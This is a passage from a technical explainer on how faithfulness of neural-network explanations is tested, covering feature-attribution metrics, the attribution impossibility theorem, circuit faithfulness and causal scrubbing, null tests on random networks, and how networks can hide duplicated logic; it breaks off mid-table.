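Deleting words in groups would reveal the joint effect of "excellent" and "superb", but a 30-word review has more than a billion possible groups. A more practical method is to group features that are likely to overlap, then score each group. Researchers at Wells Fargo do this in a procedure for explaining loan refusals, which *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines in detail. Several measures of credit history, for instance, can form a single factor with its own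 Shapley value. In the film example, "excellent" and "superb" would get a joint score of 0.60. The method can only help with overlaps that someone anticipated.

Redundant features can also make explanations change when a model is retrained. If income and debt-to-income ratio carry similar information, one training run may produce a model that relies mainly on income, and the next may produce one that relies on the ratio. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) reports unstable SHAP rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. The evidence comes mostly from models built from decision trees, so the figure may not hold for neural networks. A ranking that reverses between training runs doesn't show that either explanation is unfaithful, since the two models may use different features.

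Repeated information in the input is different from hidden duplication inside the network. The film network has two redundant words but only one neuron that responds to them. If it had two copies of that neuron, each contributing 0.30, every number in both tables would stay the same, because those numbers depend only on the network's outputs.

### Unfamiliar inputs and retraining

A review with its highest-scoring words cut out may look like nothing in the training data. If the predicted probability falls, the missing words may have mattered, or the network may behave erratically on broken text.

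The problem also depends on what replaces the deleted part. A tester can black out a patch of an image, blur it, fill it with noise or use another program to predict what belongs there. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that this choice strongly affects which attribution method ranks highest on deletion and insertion tests.

Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026), in *DocXEval*, looked for suitable replacements by experiment. They worked with models that read scanned documents, where words, their positions and the page image each need a different replacement. For each combination of candidate replacements, they replaced between 10% and 80% of the features at random and measured how well the model still performed. This makes the choice less arbitrary, but someone still has to supply the candidates.

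Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a different remedy in 2019, called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The tester removes the highest-scoring features from both the training and the test data, trains a new model on what is left and measures its accuracy. The new model was trained on damaged inputs, so they are no longer unfamiliar to it. If its accuracy falls sharply, the removed features held information that the remaining ones didn't.

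But Hsia and colleagues object that the retrained model is not the model someone wanted to explain. In the film example, suppose "excellent" and "superb" usually appear together, and the original network relies only on "excellent". If the tester removes that word and trains a new network, the new network can learn to use "superb" and be just as accurate. An explanation that correctly identified "excellent" would then score poorly on ROAR.

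Peter Hase and colleagues suggested adding randomly masked copies of each example to the training data from the start. Deletion then produces inputs that the network has learned to handle, and the tester can examine that same network. This doesn't help someone who has to explain a network already trained without masking.

### Better scores with the same explanations

Hsia and colleagues raised deletion scores without changing the model's predictions or explanations on ordinary test inputs. They added a second model that recognized whether a text was a complete review, only the words chosen by an explanation, or a review without those words. Complete reviews went to the original model. The system assigned the original answer 100% confidence when given only the chosen words and 0% when given the leftover text.

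The table gives comprehensiveness on film reviews before and after this change:

| Explanation method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 |

Sufficiency improved by 0.05 on average. It had less room to improve because the original model was already 85.8% confident on average when it saw only the chosen words. Even randomly chosen words ended with a higher comprehensiveness score than any real method had at the start.

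The scores rose because the system did respond differently to incomplete text, but people use the scores to learn how a model handles complete reviews, and its handling of those had not changed. The experiment most undermines leaderboards on which developers submit a model and an explanation method together. It is less of a problem for an auditor comparing several explanations of one fixed network that nobody has built to pass the test.

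Comparing scores between models is risky even without manipulation. Comprehensiveness can't exceed the model's confidence on the full text, so if the model gives an answer with 60% confidence, an explanation of that answer can score at most 0.60, however good it is.

### Do the scores depend on what the network learned?

In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues introduced a test that changes the network rather than the input. The tester makes a saliency map for a trained network, replaces the network's weights with random numbers and makes the map again. If the two maps look alike, the method can't reflect anything that the network learned. The test is an early example of a null test, which researchers also use to check explanations of internal components.

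Some methods failed because their maps didn't depend on the model or its training data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes that a saliency map may still look plausible after the weights have been randomized, so a reader can't spot the problem by looking at the map.

Later work showed that passing the test is weak evidence of faithfulness. GradCAM, a popular method for image networks, passes the test. It starts from activation maps, which record where in the image each filter in the network responds. It multiplies each map by a weight that reflects the filter's average effect on the answer, then adds the maps together and drops any negative values. Because the same weight applies to the whole map, GradCAM can credit places that the rest of the network ignores.

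In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau trained an image network with the connections from the lower part of its last activation maps permanently set to zero, which blocked the bottom 24% of the picture from affecting the answer. The right label was still among the network's top five guesses 87.0% of the time, compared with 90.4% for the same design without the block. They then showed it images with one object in the visible part and another in the blocked part.

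A faithful map would be blank in the blocked part. Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured the size of the map there as a percentage of the size of the whole map, where size is the square root of the sum of squared scores. GradCAM averaged 22.7% on one set of images and 21.6% on another. Six related methods also highlighted the blocked part, with averages from 18.5% to 55.8%. Only HiResCAM, whose designers had criticized using one weight for a whole map, scored zero.

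Randomizing the weights doesn't catch this error, because GradCAM's maps change with the weights. A program that used the network's weights to seed a random number generator and returned the random numbers as scores would also pass this test, because its output would change completely whenever the weights changed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes correcting for false results on random networks as a low bar. It suggests also comparing the trained network with milder alternatives, such as a partly trained version or one in which only some blocks are random.

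The blocked image network is more informative because its builders knew part of the correct answer. This kind of test can prove a method wrong, but a method that does well on a purpose-built network may still fail on an ordinary one.

### An impossibility theorem

People often assume that if income has a positive score in a loan decision, a higher income would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this inference is unreliable for any attribution method with two properties, which both integrated gradients and SHAP have:

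- Completeness: the scores add up to the model's output minus its average output on the baseline.
- Linearity: if the model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

Suppose two loan models each add a contribution from income to contributions from other features:

| Income | Contribution in model A | Contribution in model B |
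|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | 0 |
| $40,000 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| $50,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| $60,000 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

If an applicant earns $50,000 and the baseline is $0, the two properties force income's score to be 0.50 in both models. But a $10,000 raise would help the applicant under model A and hurt them under model B. The score depends only on each model's outputs at $0 and $50,000, so it contains no information about the slope near $50,000.

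The theorem generalizes this example. Someone sees only the scores and has to decide which of two behaviours a model shows near an input, such as rising or falling with income. Let specificity be the chance of a correct decision when the first behaviour is true, and sensitivity the chance when the second is true, each for the least favourable model. Then:

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin flip already achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the scores give no guaranteed improvement over guessing.

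The theorem needs two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary around its current value and the baseline includes values outside the range the person is asking about. The second is that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with a wide choice of behaviour further away. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption.

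The theorem's guarantee covers the worst-case model, so it doesn't establish whether the scores work for the networks people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They tested whether the scores could show which direction to change a feature, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing on both tests. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, sometimes did better on simple tables of data. On images, all five methods did about as well as guessing.

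Gradients reliably show whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend altering the feature and running the model many times. For the loan applicant, that would mean entering several higher incomes and recording the model's output for each.

The theorem shows that Shapley values, which divide up the difference from a baseline, don't answer the question many readers have in mind. It doesn't show that they divide up that difference incorrectly.

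### Smooth maps and faithful maps

Plain gradient maps of images often look like scattered dots, and many methods smooth them to make them easier to read. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* that this graininess often reflects how the network actually behaves, because ReLU networks can react sharply to individual pixels. A smoothed map in effect explains a different, smoother network.

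They define the explanation gap as the squared difference between the gradients of the original network and those of this implied substitute, added up over the data. Since nobody can usually inspect the substitute, they estimate the gap from how finely detailed the maps are. Their measure, expected frequency, is high when scores vary rapidly between neighbouring pixels:

estimated gap = |expected frequency of the gradient map − expected frequency of the explanation|

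On ResNet50, a standard image network, the gradient map had an expected frequency of 0.263 and GradCAM's map had 0.133, in the paper's scaled units. The gap between them, 0.130, was the largest of any method tested. SmoothGrad's gap was 0.017. GradCAM also had the largest gap on a vision transformer, at 0.041.

These figures show how much detail a method removes, but they are a limited test of faithfulness. Plain gradients have a gap of zero by definition, even though they gave no credit to "excellent" or "superb" in the film example. The estimate also does not take position into account, so moving every highlight to the wrong part of the image could leave the estimate unchanged.

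Developers can get smoother maps without this drawback by changing the network before training it, but someone explaining a finished network can't make that change. When Mehrpanah and colleagues trained a network with a rounded version of ReLU, the expected frequency of its plain gradient maps was 0.202, compared with 0.390 for ordinary ReLU.

### Do the tests agree with each other?

Saifullah and colleagues recently compared 13 attribution methods using 17 metrics, eight datasets and four models. Several faithfulness metrics agreed moderately or strongly, but two others, Monotonicity and Infidelity, gave unreliable results. The most faithful method overall was occlusion, which hides parts of the input and records the change in output. However, deletion tests may favour occlusion because they also remove parts of the input.

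*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) ranked four explanation methods with a new metric and compared the rankings with those from established metrics. Over 1,040 combinations of dataset, model and data split, the average rank correlation was 0.452 with a metric called faithfulness correlation and 0.433 with infidelity, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Earlier work by Tomsett and colleagues found that several popular metrics correlated only weakly with each other, and that the best method by one metric was often the worst by another.

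Infidelity shows how such reversals can happen. It measures how well the scores φ predict what happens when someone subtracts an amount I from the input:

infidelity = average of (φ · I − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²

Here φ · I multiplies each score by the change to its feature and adds up the results. In the film example, if the tester deletes only "excellent", the word's gradient of 0 correctly predicts no change, while its integrated gradients score of 0.30 predicts a drop that doesn't happen. If the tester deletes "excellent" and "superb" together, integrated gradients correctly predicts a drop of 0.60, while the gradients wrongly predict none. Either method can predict more accurately, depending on which deletions the tester chooses.

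Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can each rank a pair of explanations in the opposite order from the others. They argue that we should expect this, because a list of scores can be interpreted in different ways. It could mean that the network's answer depends on the top features, that those features are enough to produce the answer, or that the scores predict the effect of each change to the input. The right test depends on which of these claims someone is relying on.

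One case study is the notice US lenders must send when they refuse credit, which states the principal reasons. The official interpretation of the rules allows more than one way to choose these reasons. A lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or below the average for those who only just passed. An applicant whose income is typical of all applicants but low compared with those who only just passed could receive different reasons under the two methods, and both could accurately describe the model.

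These notices are also meant to help applicants improve their chances. A Shapley value can show how much income contributed to the gap between the applicant and an approved customer, but the impossibility theorem means the lender can't infer from this number alone that a higher income would help. To find out, the lender has to run the model again with a higher income.

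## How are accounts of a network's internal workings tested?

Researchers test an account of a network's internal workings by changing parts of the network and comparing the results with what the account predicts. They may ablate everything outside a circuit, swap values that should be interchangeable, or copy in a value that should change the network's answer. A wrong prediction is strong evidence against an account, but correct predictions are weaker evidence for it, because researchers can try only some of the possible changes and a different account may predict the results equally well.

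### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Anyone who proposes a circuit claims that certain components carry out a behaviour and that the rest of the network matters little to it. The basic test is to ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the behaviour remains.

Suppose the logit difference on a task averages 3.0 for the full network, 0.2 with every component ablated and 2.6 with only the circuit intact. Then:

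faithfulness = (circuit − everything ablated) / (full network − everything ablated) = (2.6 − 0.2) / (3.0 − 0.2) ≈ 0.86

The circuit accounts for about 86% of the behaviour on these inputs. The score can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that reduce the correct answer's lead. For example, if the circuit alone had a logit difference of 3.3, the score would be 1.11.

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) ran a test of this kind on GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They used sentences that name two people, say Mary and John, and stop just before naming the person John gives something to. The model should fill in "Mary". The circuit they proposed for this task has 26 heads. Some detect that "John" appears twice, some steer attention away from the repeated name, and some copy the remaining name to the output.

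To test the circuit, they replaced the values of the heads outside it with averages over similar sentences that contained three different names. This removed the information about which name was repeated but kept the grammar. They measured faithfulness as the gap |F(M) − F(C)|, where F is the average logit difference, M is the full model and C is the circuit. The full model's logit difference was 3.56 and the gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference.

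A circuit can pass this test and still omit components that the network uses, for instance when the network has two parallel copies of the same circuit. Wang and colleagues therefore added two criteria:

- Completeness: for every set K of components in C, |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small.
- Minimality: for every component v in C, there should be some set K of other components in C for which |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)| is large.

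Suppose someone tests completeness by removing the same two heads from the circuit and the full network in the first example. The logit difference falls from 2.6 to 0.4 in the circuit, but only from 3.0 to 2.5 in the full network. The gap of 2.1 between the two results means that something outside the circuit can do what those heads do.

The minimality test allows for heads in the circuit that duplicate each other. Removing one head may change nothing because a similar head does the same job, so the tester can remove the similar head first. If removing the original head then lowers the logit difference from 2.5 to 0.9, its score is 1.6 and it belongs in the circuit.

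Nobody can test completeness on every set, since even 26 heads have more than 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random sets and whole classes of similar heads, and found only small gaps. They then searched for the largest gap they could find by building sets one component at a time. The circuit failed this hardest version of the test, with a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference.

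A worse circuit would also have scored better on faithfulness alone. This simpler version left out several kinds of head and had a gap of only 0.1, but removing random sets or whole classes of heads quickly showed that it was incomplete. Every component in the full circuit had a minimality score of at least 1% of the original logit difference, so each one does something, although some contribute very little.

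Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, then repeating both names should cause errors. When they added a sentence with an extra mention of the correct name, the model rated the wrong name as more likely than the correct one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of the wrong name had no such effect. The result supports the claim that the model detects repetition, but doesn't show which heads do it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people could have found these examples without the circuit.

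### How the choice of ablation changes the score

A circuit's score depends on what the experimenter substitutes for the components outside it. Suppose a network has to choose between names. A head outside the circuit outputs about 5 for every sentence, and a head inside the circuit works only when it receives that 5. The circuit still works if the experimenter replaces the outside head's output with its average, but fails if the experimenter replaces it with zero. The outside head belongs in the explanation if that is meant to cover everything the choice requires, but not if it is meant to cover only how the network chooses between names.

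Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identified six choices that go into such a test:

- how finely to divide the network, for example into layers, heads or neurons
- whether to ablate whole components, single connections or complete paths from input to output
- what value to put in place of the original
- whether to ablate at every token or only at some
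- whether to disrupt a normal run or restore a disrupted one
- whether to alter the circuit or everything outside it

In a comparison of seven earlier studies, no two had made the same choices about how to test a circuit. Some of the differences are easy to overlook. For example, if an experimenter runs the network on an altered prompt and copies in the circuit's values from the normal prompt, information from the normal prompt can reach the output through connections that aren't in the circuit. Running the normal prompt and replacing the values on every connection outside the circuit prevents this.

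Miller and colleagues retested three published circuits, including the one for names in GPT-2. Wang and colleagues had described that circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. Small changes in method often produced significantly different scores. Miller and colleagues concluded that the scores reflect the experimenters' choices as well as the circuit, because the ablation partly determines what task the circuit has to perform. They called for clearer claims about what a circuit is meant to explain, but didn't recommend one correct method. A figure such as "87% faithful" therefore means little without a description of the ablation.

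Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) later tried to make the tests more formal. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, they turned the idea of a circuit into hypotheses that experiments can reject, and applied their tests to published circuits. A circuit that helps a small model complete the documentation of Python functions passed the minimality test. But removing 20% of the connections from two of the circuits barely changed how well they approximated the model, so many of those connections may have been unnecessary.

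*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites 2025 work by Méloux, Portet and Peyrard in which circuits varied with minor experimental choices, as Miller and colleagues had also reported. It also extends the testing practice of Shi and colleagues from circuits to other kinds of explanation.

### Causal scrubbing

Some accounts specify what each component computes as well as which components matter. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) is a method for testing these accounts. The tester replaces values inside the network with values from other inputs wherever the account implies the swap shouldn't matter. If the network then performs worse, the account is wrong or incomplete.

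Take a network that receives three numbers and returns "true" if either of the first two is greater than 3. According to the proposed account, component A checks the first number, B checks the second, and D combines their results. Component C also feeds into D but doesn't matter. Suppose the tester starts with the input 5, 6, 7, for which the answer is "true":

1. D should depend only on whether either of the first two numbers is greater than 3. The tester picks a random input with the same answer, such as 8, 0, 4, and uses it to work out D.
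2. For 8, 0, 4, A's check should succeed and B's should fail. The tester picks a random input that gives the same result for A, such as 4, 2, 9, and another for B, such as 7, 1, 5.
3. A should use only the first number. The tester keeps the 4 and takes the other two numbers from a random input, so that A runs on 4, 9, 3. In the same way, B keeps its 1 and runs on 6, 1, 2.
4. C gets its value from yet another random input.
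5. The tester feeds these values of A, B and C into D and compares the output with the correct answer for 5, 6, 7.

If the account is right, the output is still "true". If A also uses the third number, some of these swaps will produce the wrong answer. The tester repeats the procedure many times and averages the loss, a measure of how wrong the outputs are:

performance recovered = (loss with shuffled labels − loss after scrubbing) / (loss with shuffled labels − original loss)

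Redwood Research tried this on a small network that checks whether brackets are balanced. They began with a general claim about what three attention heads check, then added either or both of two more detailed claims about how the heads do it. The performance recovered was 88% with one of the detailed claims, 84% with the other, and 72% with both. More detailed accounts permit more swaps and so have more chances to fail, which means a vague account can score higher than a detailed one that explains more.

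The method also showed that a well-known account of induction heads, which help a language model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, was incomplete. In a two-layer model, a simple version of the account recovered only 35% of performance. A version that allowed information to travel by additional routes recovered 86%.

It is less clear how good 86% is. One of the post's authors later commented that they had been wrong to think they knew how to interpret the scores. A score of 95% would have suggested that an account was basically correct, but a lower score could mean that it missed either minor details or something essential. The findings led the group to stop working on interpretability a few months later.

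Causal scrubbing can't distinguish between two features that always occur together in the data. For example, if the first number in the input is even whenever it is greater than 3 and odd otherwise, the test can't show whether component A detects that the number is even or that it is greater than 3. The test can also overrate an account that ignores components working against the behaviour. It can miss a backup that switches on only when A fails, because the tester replaces A's value with an equivalent one and never disables A.

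### Interchange-intervention accuracy

Causal scrubbing swaps activations between inputs only where the swap should, according to the account, preserve the network's answer. Interchange interventions can also include swaps that should change the answer. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the network's output matches the account's prediction.

The measure belongs to causal abstraction, a theory that Geiger and colleagues developed to define when a simple algorithm is a faithful simplification of a network.

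Suppose the account of the network with components A and B is wrong, and A actually checks both numbers while the network ignores B. The account still predicts every ordinary output correctly. The table shows what happens when a tester copies A's value from a source run into a base run. The table omits the third number because it has no effect.

| Base | Source | Account's prediction | Network's output |
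|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 0 | 1, 2 | false | false |
| 5, 0 | 1, 6 | false | true |
| 1, 6 | 5, 0 | true | true |
| 1, 6 | 1, 2 | true | false |

According to the account, A should carry "false" when the source is (1, 6), because the first number is not greater than 3. But A carries "true" because its value also depends on the 6. The account is right on two of the four swaps, an accuracy of 50%, even though it predicts ordinary outputs perfectly.

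A low score doesn't necessarily refute the proposed algorithm, because the tester may have looked for its steps in the wrong components. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* identifies this as a clear limitation of the method, since researchers have to work out which correspondences between algorithm and network to test.

Some methods automatically search for the part of a network that carries a result, for instance by learning which combination of neurons to look at. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a very flexible search can achieve high accuracy even when the network doesn't implement the proposed algorithm. Two incompatible accounts of the same network can also both score highly.

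Researchers often report the accuracy as a single number, although they usually test only a sample of swaps. If the network and the account agree on 90 of 100 random swaps, the rate of agreement across all possible swaps could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 94%.

### Networks whose logic is known

Nobody knows the correct account of an ordinary trained network, so it is hard to tell whether a method has found it. Some researchers therefore build networks whose logic they know. Tracr (Lindner et al., 2023) translates a short program directly into a network's weights. InterpBench (Gupta et al., 2024) is a set of networks trained to follow chosen algorithms. Training penalizes a network whenever its output after an interchange intervention differs from the algorithm's.

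Researchers can score a method against the right answer when they already know how the network works. Suppose a program uses four components, and a method for finding circuits returns five, three of which are correct. The method has found 75% of the real circuit, and 60% of the components it returned are correct.

The main objection is that such networks are tidier than ordinary ones. A compiler can give each step of a program its own place in the network, but Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that single neurons and attention heads in trained networks often respond to several unrelated things. They also warn that a focus on toy models could encourage methods that don't work in settings that matter more for safety. InterpBench partly answers the objection by training its networks, but that training also pushes each step into its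 assigned place.

Failure on a network whose logic is known is more informative than success. If a method misses logic that someone deliberately put into a tidy network, there is little reason to trust it on a messier one. Success is usually not evidence that the method can find duplicated logic, since a compiled network has a second copy only if its builder adds one.

Researchers can also test an account of part of an ordinary network by rebuilding that part by hand. According to Sharkey and colleagues, Cammarata and colleagues did this with neurons in an image network that detect curves, replacing parts of the detector with simple handmade versions based on their account. This shows whether someone understands a part well enough to rebuild it, although the handmade part could reach the same results by different steps.

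### Stating what an explanation should predict

Existing tests measure different things, so their scores are hard to compare. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that researchers first state which causal questions an explanation should answer, such as "What would the network output if we set this neuron to zero?"

The paper calls any explanation a surrogate model. This is a broader use of the term than a simpler model trained to imitate the network, since it covers any simpler description that predicts answers to the declared questions. Researchers have to specify three things:

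- μ, the questions and how much weight each one gets
- E, the explanations they are willing to consider, such as all possible circuits made of attention heads
- D, a measure of the error between the network's answer and the explanation's answer

The score of an explanation e is then its average error:

L(e) = average of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q), over questions q drawn from μ

Suppose a circuit predicts the logit difference after three ablations, with errors of 0, 0.1 and 1.9. Its average error is 0.67. If the researchers had declared only the first two ablations, the average would have been 0.05. Both figures are correct, but the lower one supports a narrower claim because it covers only two of the ablations.

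Existing tests fit this scheme. In a test of a circuit's faithfulness, the question is what the network outputs when everything outside the circuit is missing. Interchange-intervention accuracy is 1 − L if the questions are equally weighted interchange interventions and D is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one.

The paper distinguishes four types of failure:

- Estimation error: the result changes with the sample of inputs, the random seed or other settings, or researchers haven't corrected for making many comparisons.
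- Misspecification: even the best explanation in E has a large error. For example, researchers may consider only linear descriptions of a step that isn't linear.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- Mismatch between measurement and claim: researchers measure one thing and claim another. For example, they show that someone can read a concept from a network's activations, and conclude that the network computes it.

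More data reduces estimation error, and a wider choice of explanations can reduce misspecification. Neither solves non-identifiability, which the paper describes as the deeper problem. If it arises because many models fit the same data, researchers can restrict the kinds of explanation they allow. It can also arise from overdetermination, as when a network has two paths that are each sufficient for the answer. Researchers then need to ask more questions, usually through more targeted interventions. If several explanations still fit, the paper recommends reporting all of them.

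Researchers using the framework can still choose questions that favour their preferred explanation. But if they have to declare the questions, readers can at least see which ones they left out.

### Null tests on random networks

The paper's title refers to a 2009 experiment in which Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found areas of its brain that seemed to respond. The analysis tested many small areas without correcting for the number of tests, so some seemed to respond by chance.

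*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a similar result for BERT, a language model, with random weights. The study ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the network and averaged the activations for each sentence at every layer. It then tested each of the main directions in which these averages varied for a correlation with whether the sentence was positive or negative. Some correlations passed the usual threshold of p < 0.05, although the network had learned nothing. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the activations, also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

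If someone makes 600 comparisons on pure noise, about 30 will pass the usual threshold of 0.05. A standard correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which here gives about 0.00008. According to the paper, its weak correlations would probably not survive this correction. The paper describes such false positives as an easier problem than results that are far better than chance but no better than a random network would produce.

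One test used 1,000 sentences to compare sentiment probes on an ordinary trained BERT with probes on 100 versions with random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random models. The words themselves probably carry much of the sentiment, and enough of that information survives random layers for a probe to use it.

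The paper measures significance by counting how many of B random networks score at least as high as the trained one:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 random networks matches the trained one, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 networks can be enough to reach the usual threshold of 0.05.

Other tests showed more benefit from training. Probes trained to identify parts of speech did better on the middle layers of BERT than on the random versions. In a third test, the researchers used a small language model called Pythia-160m to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. They randomized the layers but kept the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens before the first layer. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the random layers. The trained model's final layers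 did clearly better than the random ones. Training the layers therefore helped, but much of what a probe could find was already in the embeddings.

A null test can refute the claim that a result depends on what a network learned. Passing the test doesn't show that the network uses the information, or that only one explanation fits. A trained network with two copies of the same logic could pass as easily as a network with one copy.

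### Objections to the statistical approach

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many improvements to interpretability methods so far, such as limiting probe complexity and comparing results with random baselines, are statistical remedies. This answers the possible objection that interpretability needs better methods, not more statistics. Introducing these remedies one method at a time makes it harder to see which problems remain.

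Bordt and colleagues argued in 2025 that explanations are descriptive statistics of a function, a view that doesn't depend on causal theory. The paper accepts this view for questions about what a network does when nobody intervenes. But the claim that an attention head copies a name is also a claim about what would happen if the head changed, and only an intervention can test that.

A more practical objection is that explanations should be judged by whether they help people do something. The *Causal Scrubbing* author who doubted the scores came to prefer this approach and suggested measuring performance on practical tasks instead of faithfulness. The paper agrees that usefulness matters but says such tests also need uncertainty estimates and comparisons with a null.

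When several explanations fit, scientists often choose the simplest. Ayonrinde and Jaburi have developed criteria of this kind for explanations of networks. The paper allows researchers to build such preferences into E, but notes that many incompatible circuits can be both faithful and minimal. If two copies of a mechanism are identical, simplicity gives no reason to prefer either one.

Some researchers believe that a network implements one particular algorithm and that their job is to find it. The paper doesn't reject this view, but even if there is one true algorithm, researchers can't claim to have found it until their evidence rules out the alternatives. The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses, from its requirements. A circuit from such work can be a good starting point for later tests.

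## How can a network hold the same logic twice while its explanation shows it once?

Two parts of a network can share a job, or each be able to do it alone, without changing the outputs. An explanation will show only one of them if it relies on outputs, groups both parts under one name, or leaves out whatever isn't needed to produce the outputs.

### Splitting one unit into two

Suppose a loan network has a ReLU unit that computes ReLU(m − 1), where m is the number of missed payments. The network multiplies this value by an outgoing weight of 3 to get a refusal score, and refuses the loan if the score is above 2.

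We can replace the unit with two units that have the same incoming weight and bias, and give each an outgoing weight of 1.5:

3 × ReLU(m − 1) = 1.5 × ReLU(m − 1) + 1.5 × ReLU(m − 1)

Anyone who reads the weights can still spot the copy. But multiplying the input to a ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, which makes the copy easy to disguise. If we double the second unit's incoming weight and bias and halve its outgoing weight to 0.75, its contribution stays the same:

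0.75 × ReLU(2m − 2) = 0.75 × 2 × ReLU(m − 1) = 1.5 × ReLU(m − 1)

The table shows all three versions for an applicant with three missed payments:

| Version | Incoming weight and bias | Unit value | Outgoing weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit | (1, −1) | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Exact copies | (1, −1) and (1, −1) | 2 and 2 | 1.5 and 1.5 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| Disguised copies | (1, −1) and (2, −2) | 2 and 4 | 1.5 and 0.75 | 3 + 3 = 6 |

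The three versions give every possible applicant the same score, so neither a surrogate tree nor a Shapley value for missed payments can distinguish them.

The difference matters when someone edits the network. Setting the original unit to zero stops the network from penalizing missed payments. If there are two copies and someone sets only one to zero, the score for an applicant with two missed payments drops from 3 to 1.5, and the applicant gets the loan. But the score for an applicant with three missed payments drops from 6 to 3, and that applicant is still refused. Checking only the first applicant would suggest that the edit had worked.

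Xu, Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning*, give the general rule for merging such a pair. For any positive α:

a₁ × ReLU(αz) + a₂ × ReLU(z) = (αa₁ + a₂) × ReLU(z)

Here that gives 2 × 0.75 + 1.5 = 3, the original outgoing weight.

The copies don't have to contribute equally. In *Frivolous Units*, Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019) construct networks in which copies have large outgoing weights that mostly cancel. In the loan network, the two weights could be 10 and −7, which still add up to 3. Removing the copy with weight −7 would raise the applicant's score from 6 to 20, and removing the other would lower it to −14. An analyst might conclude that one unit detects grounds for refusal and the other grounds for approval, although both compute the same thing. In another construction, the copy has an outgoing weight of zero, so removing it has no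 effect. An analyst therefore can't tell whether a unit has a copy from the size of the effect of removing it.

### Two paths that each suffice

The split units add their contributions together, but in other networks each copy can produce the full output alone. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a very small example in which the input X is 0 or 1, components A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1.

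When X is 1, setting only A or only B to zero leaves the output at 1 because the other is still 1. The output falls to 0 only when both are zero.

Shapley values give A and B one half each, because each adds 1 if we restore it first and nothing if we restore it second. But they would also give each one half in a network that outputs the average of A and B, where removing either would halve the output. The scores alone don't show which kind of network they came from.

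The possible circuits are A alone, B alone, both, or neither. With everything outside the circuit set to zero, the first three all reproduce the network's output for both values of X. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the one containing both, which is the only one that shows both paths, and leaves A and B tied. The paper proves that no preference that treats the two components alike can break this tie, because exchanging A and B leaves the network unchanged.

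Two further experiments identify that circuit. With X at 0, the researcher forces A to 1, then separately forces B to 1:

| | X = 1 | X = 0 | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A alone | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Empty circuit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The circuit with only B leaves out A, so it predicts that forcing A to 1 will not change the network's output. The output changes to 1, which refutes that circuit. Forcing B to 1 likewise refutes the circuit with only A. These are interchange interventions, since 1 is the value each component would have in a run where X is 1.

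The completeness test that Wang and colleagues used on GPT-2 small would also reveal the missing path. If the researcher sets A to zero when X is 1, the circuit that contains only A outputs 0, but the network still outputs 1.

According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, adding experiments can shrink the set of explanations that fit perfectly but never enlarge it. In this example, the researcher knows which two components to test, but finding the right interventions is still an open problem for large networks, where a redundant path may work only in certain contexts.

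### Four grades of duplication

Some copies are much easier to find than others:

| Grade | What the copies have in common | How to find them |
|---|---|---|
| Exact clones | The same incoming weights and bias | Compare the weights |
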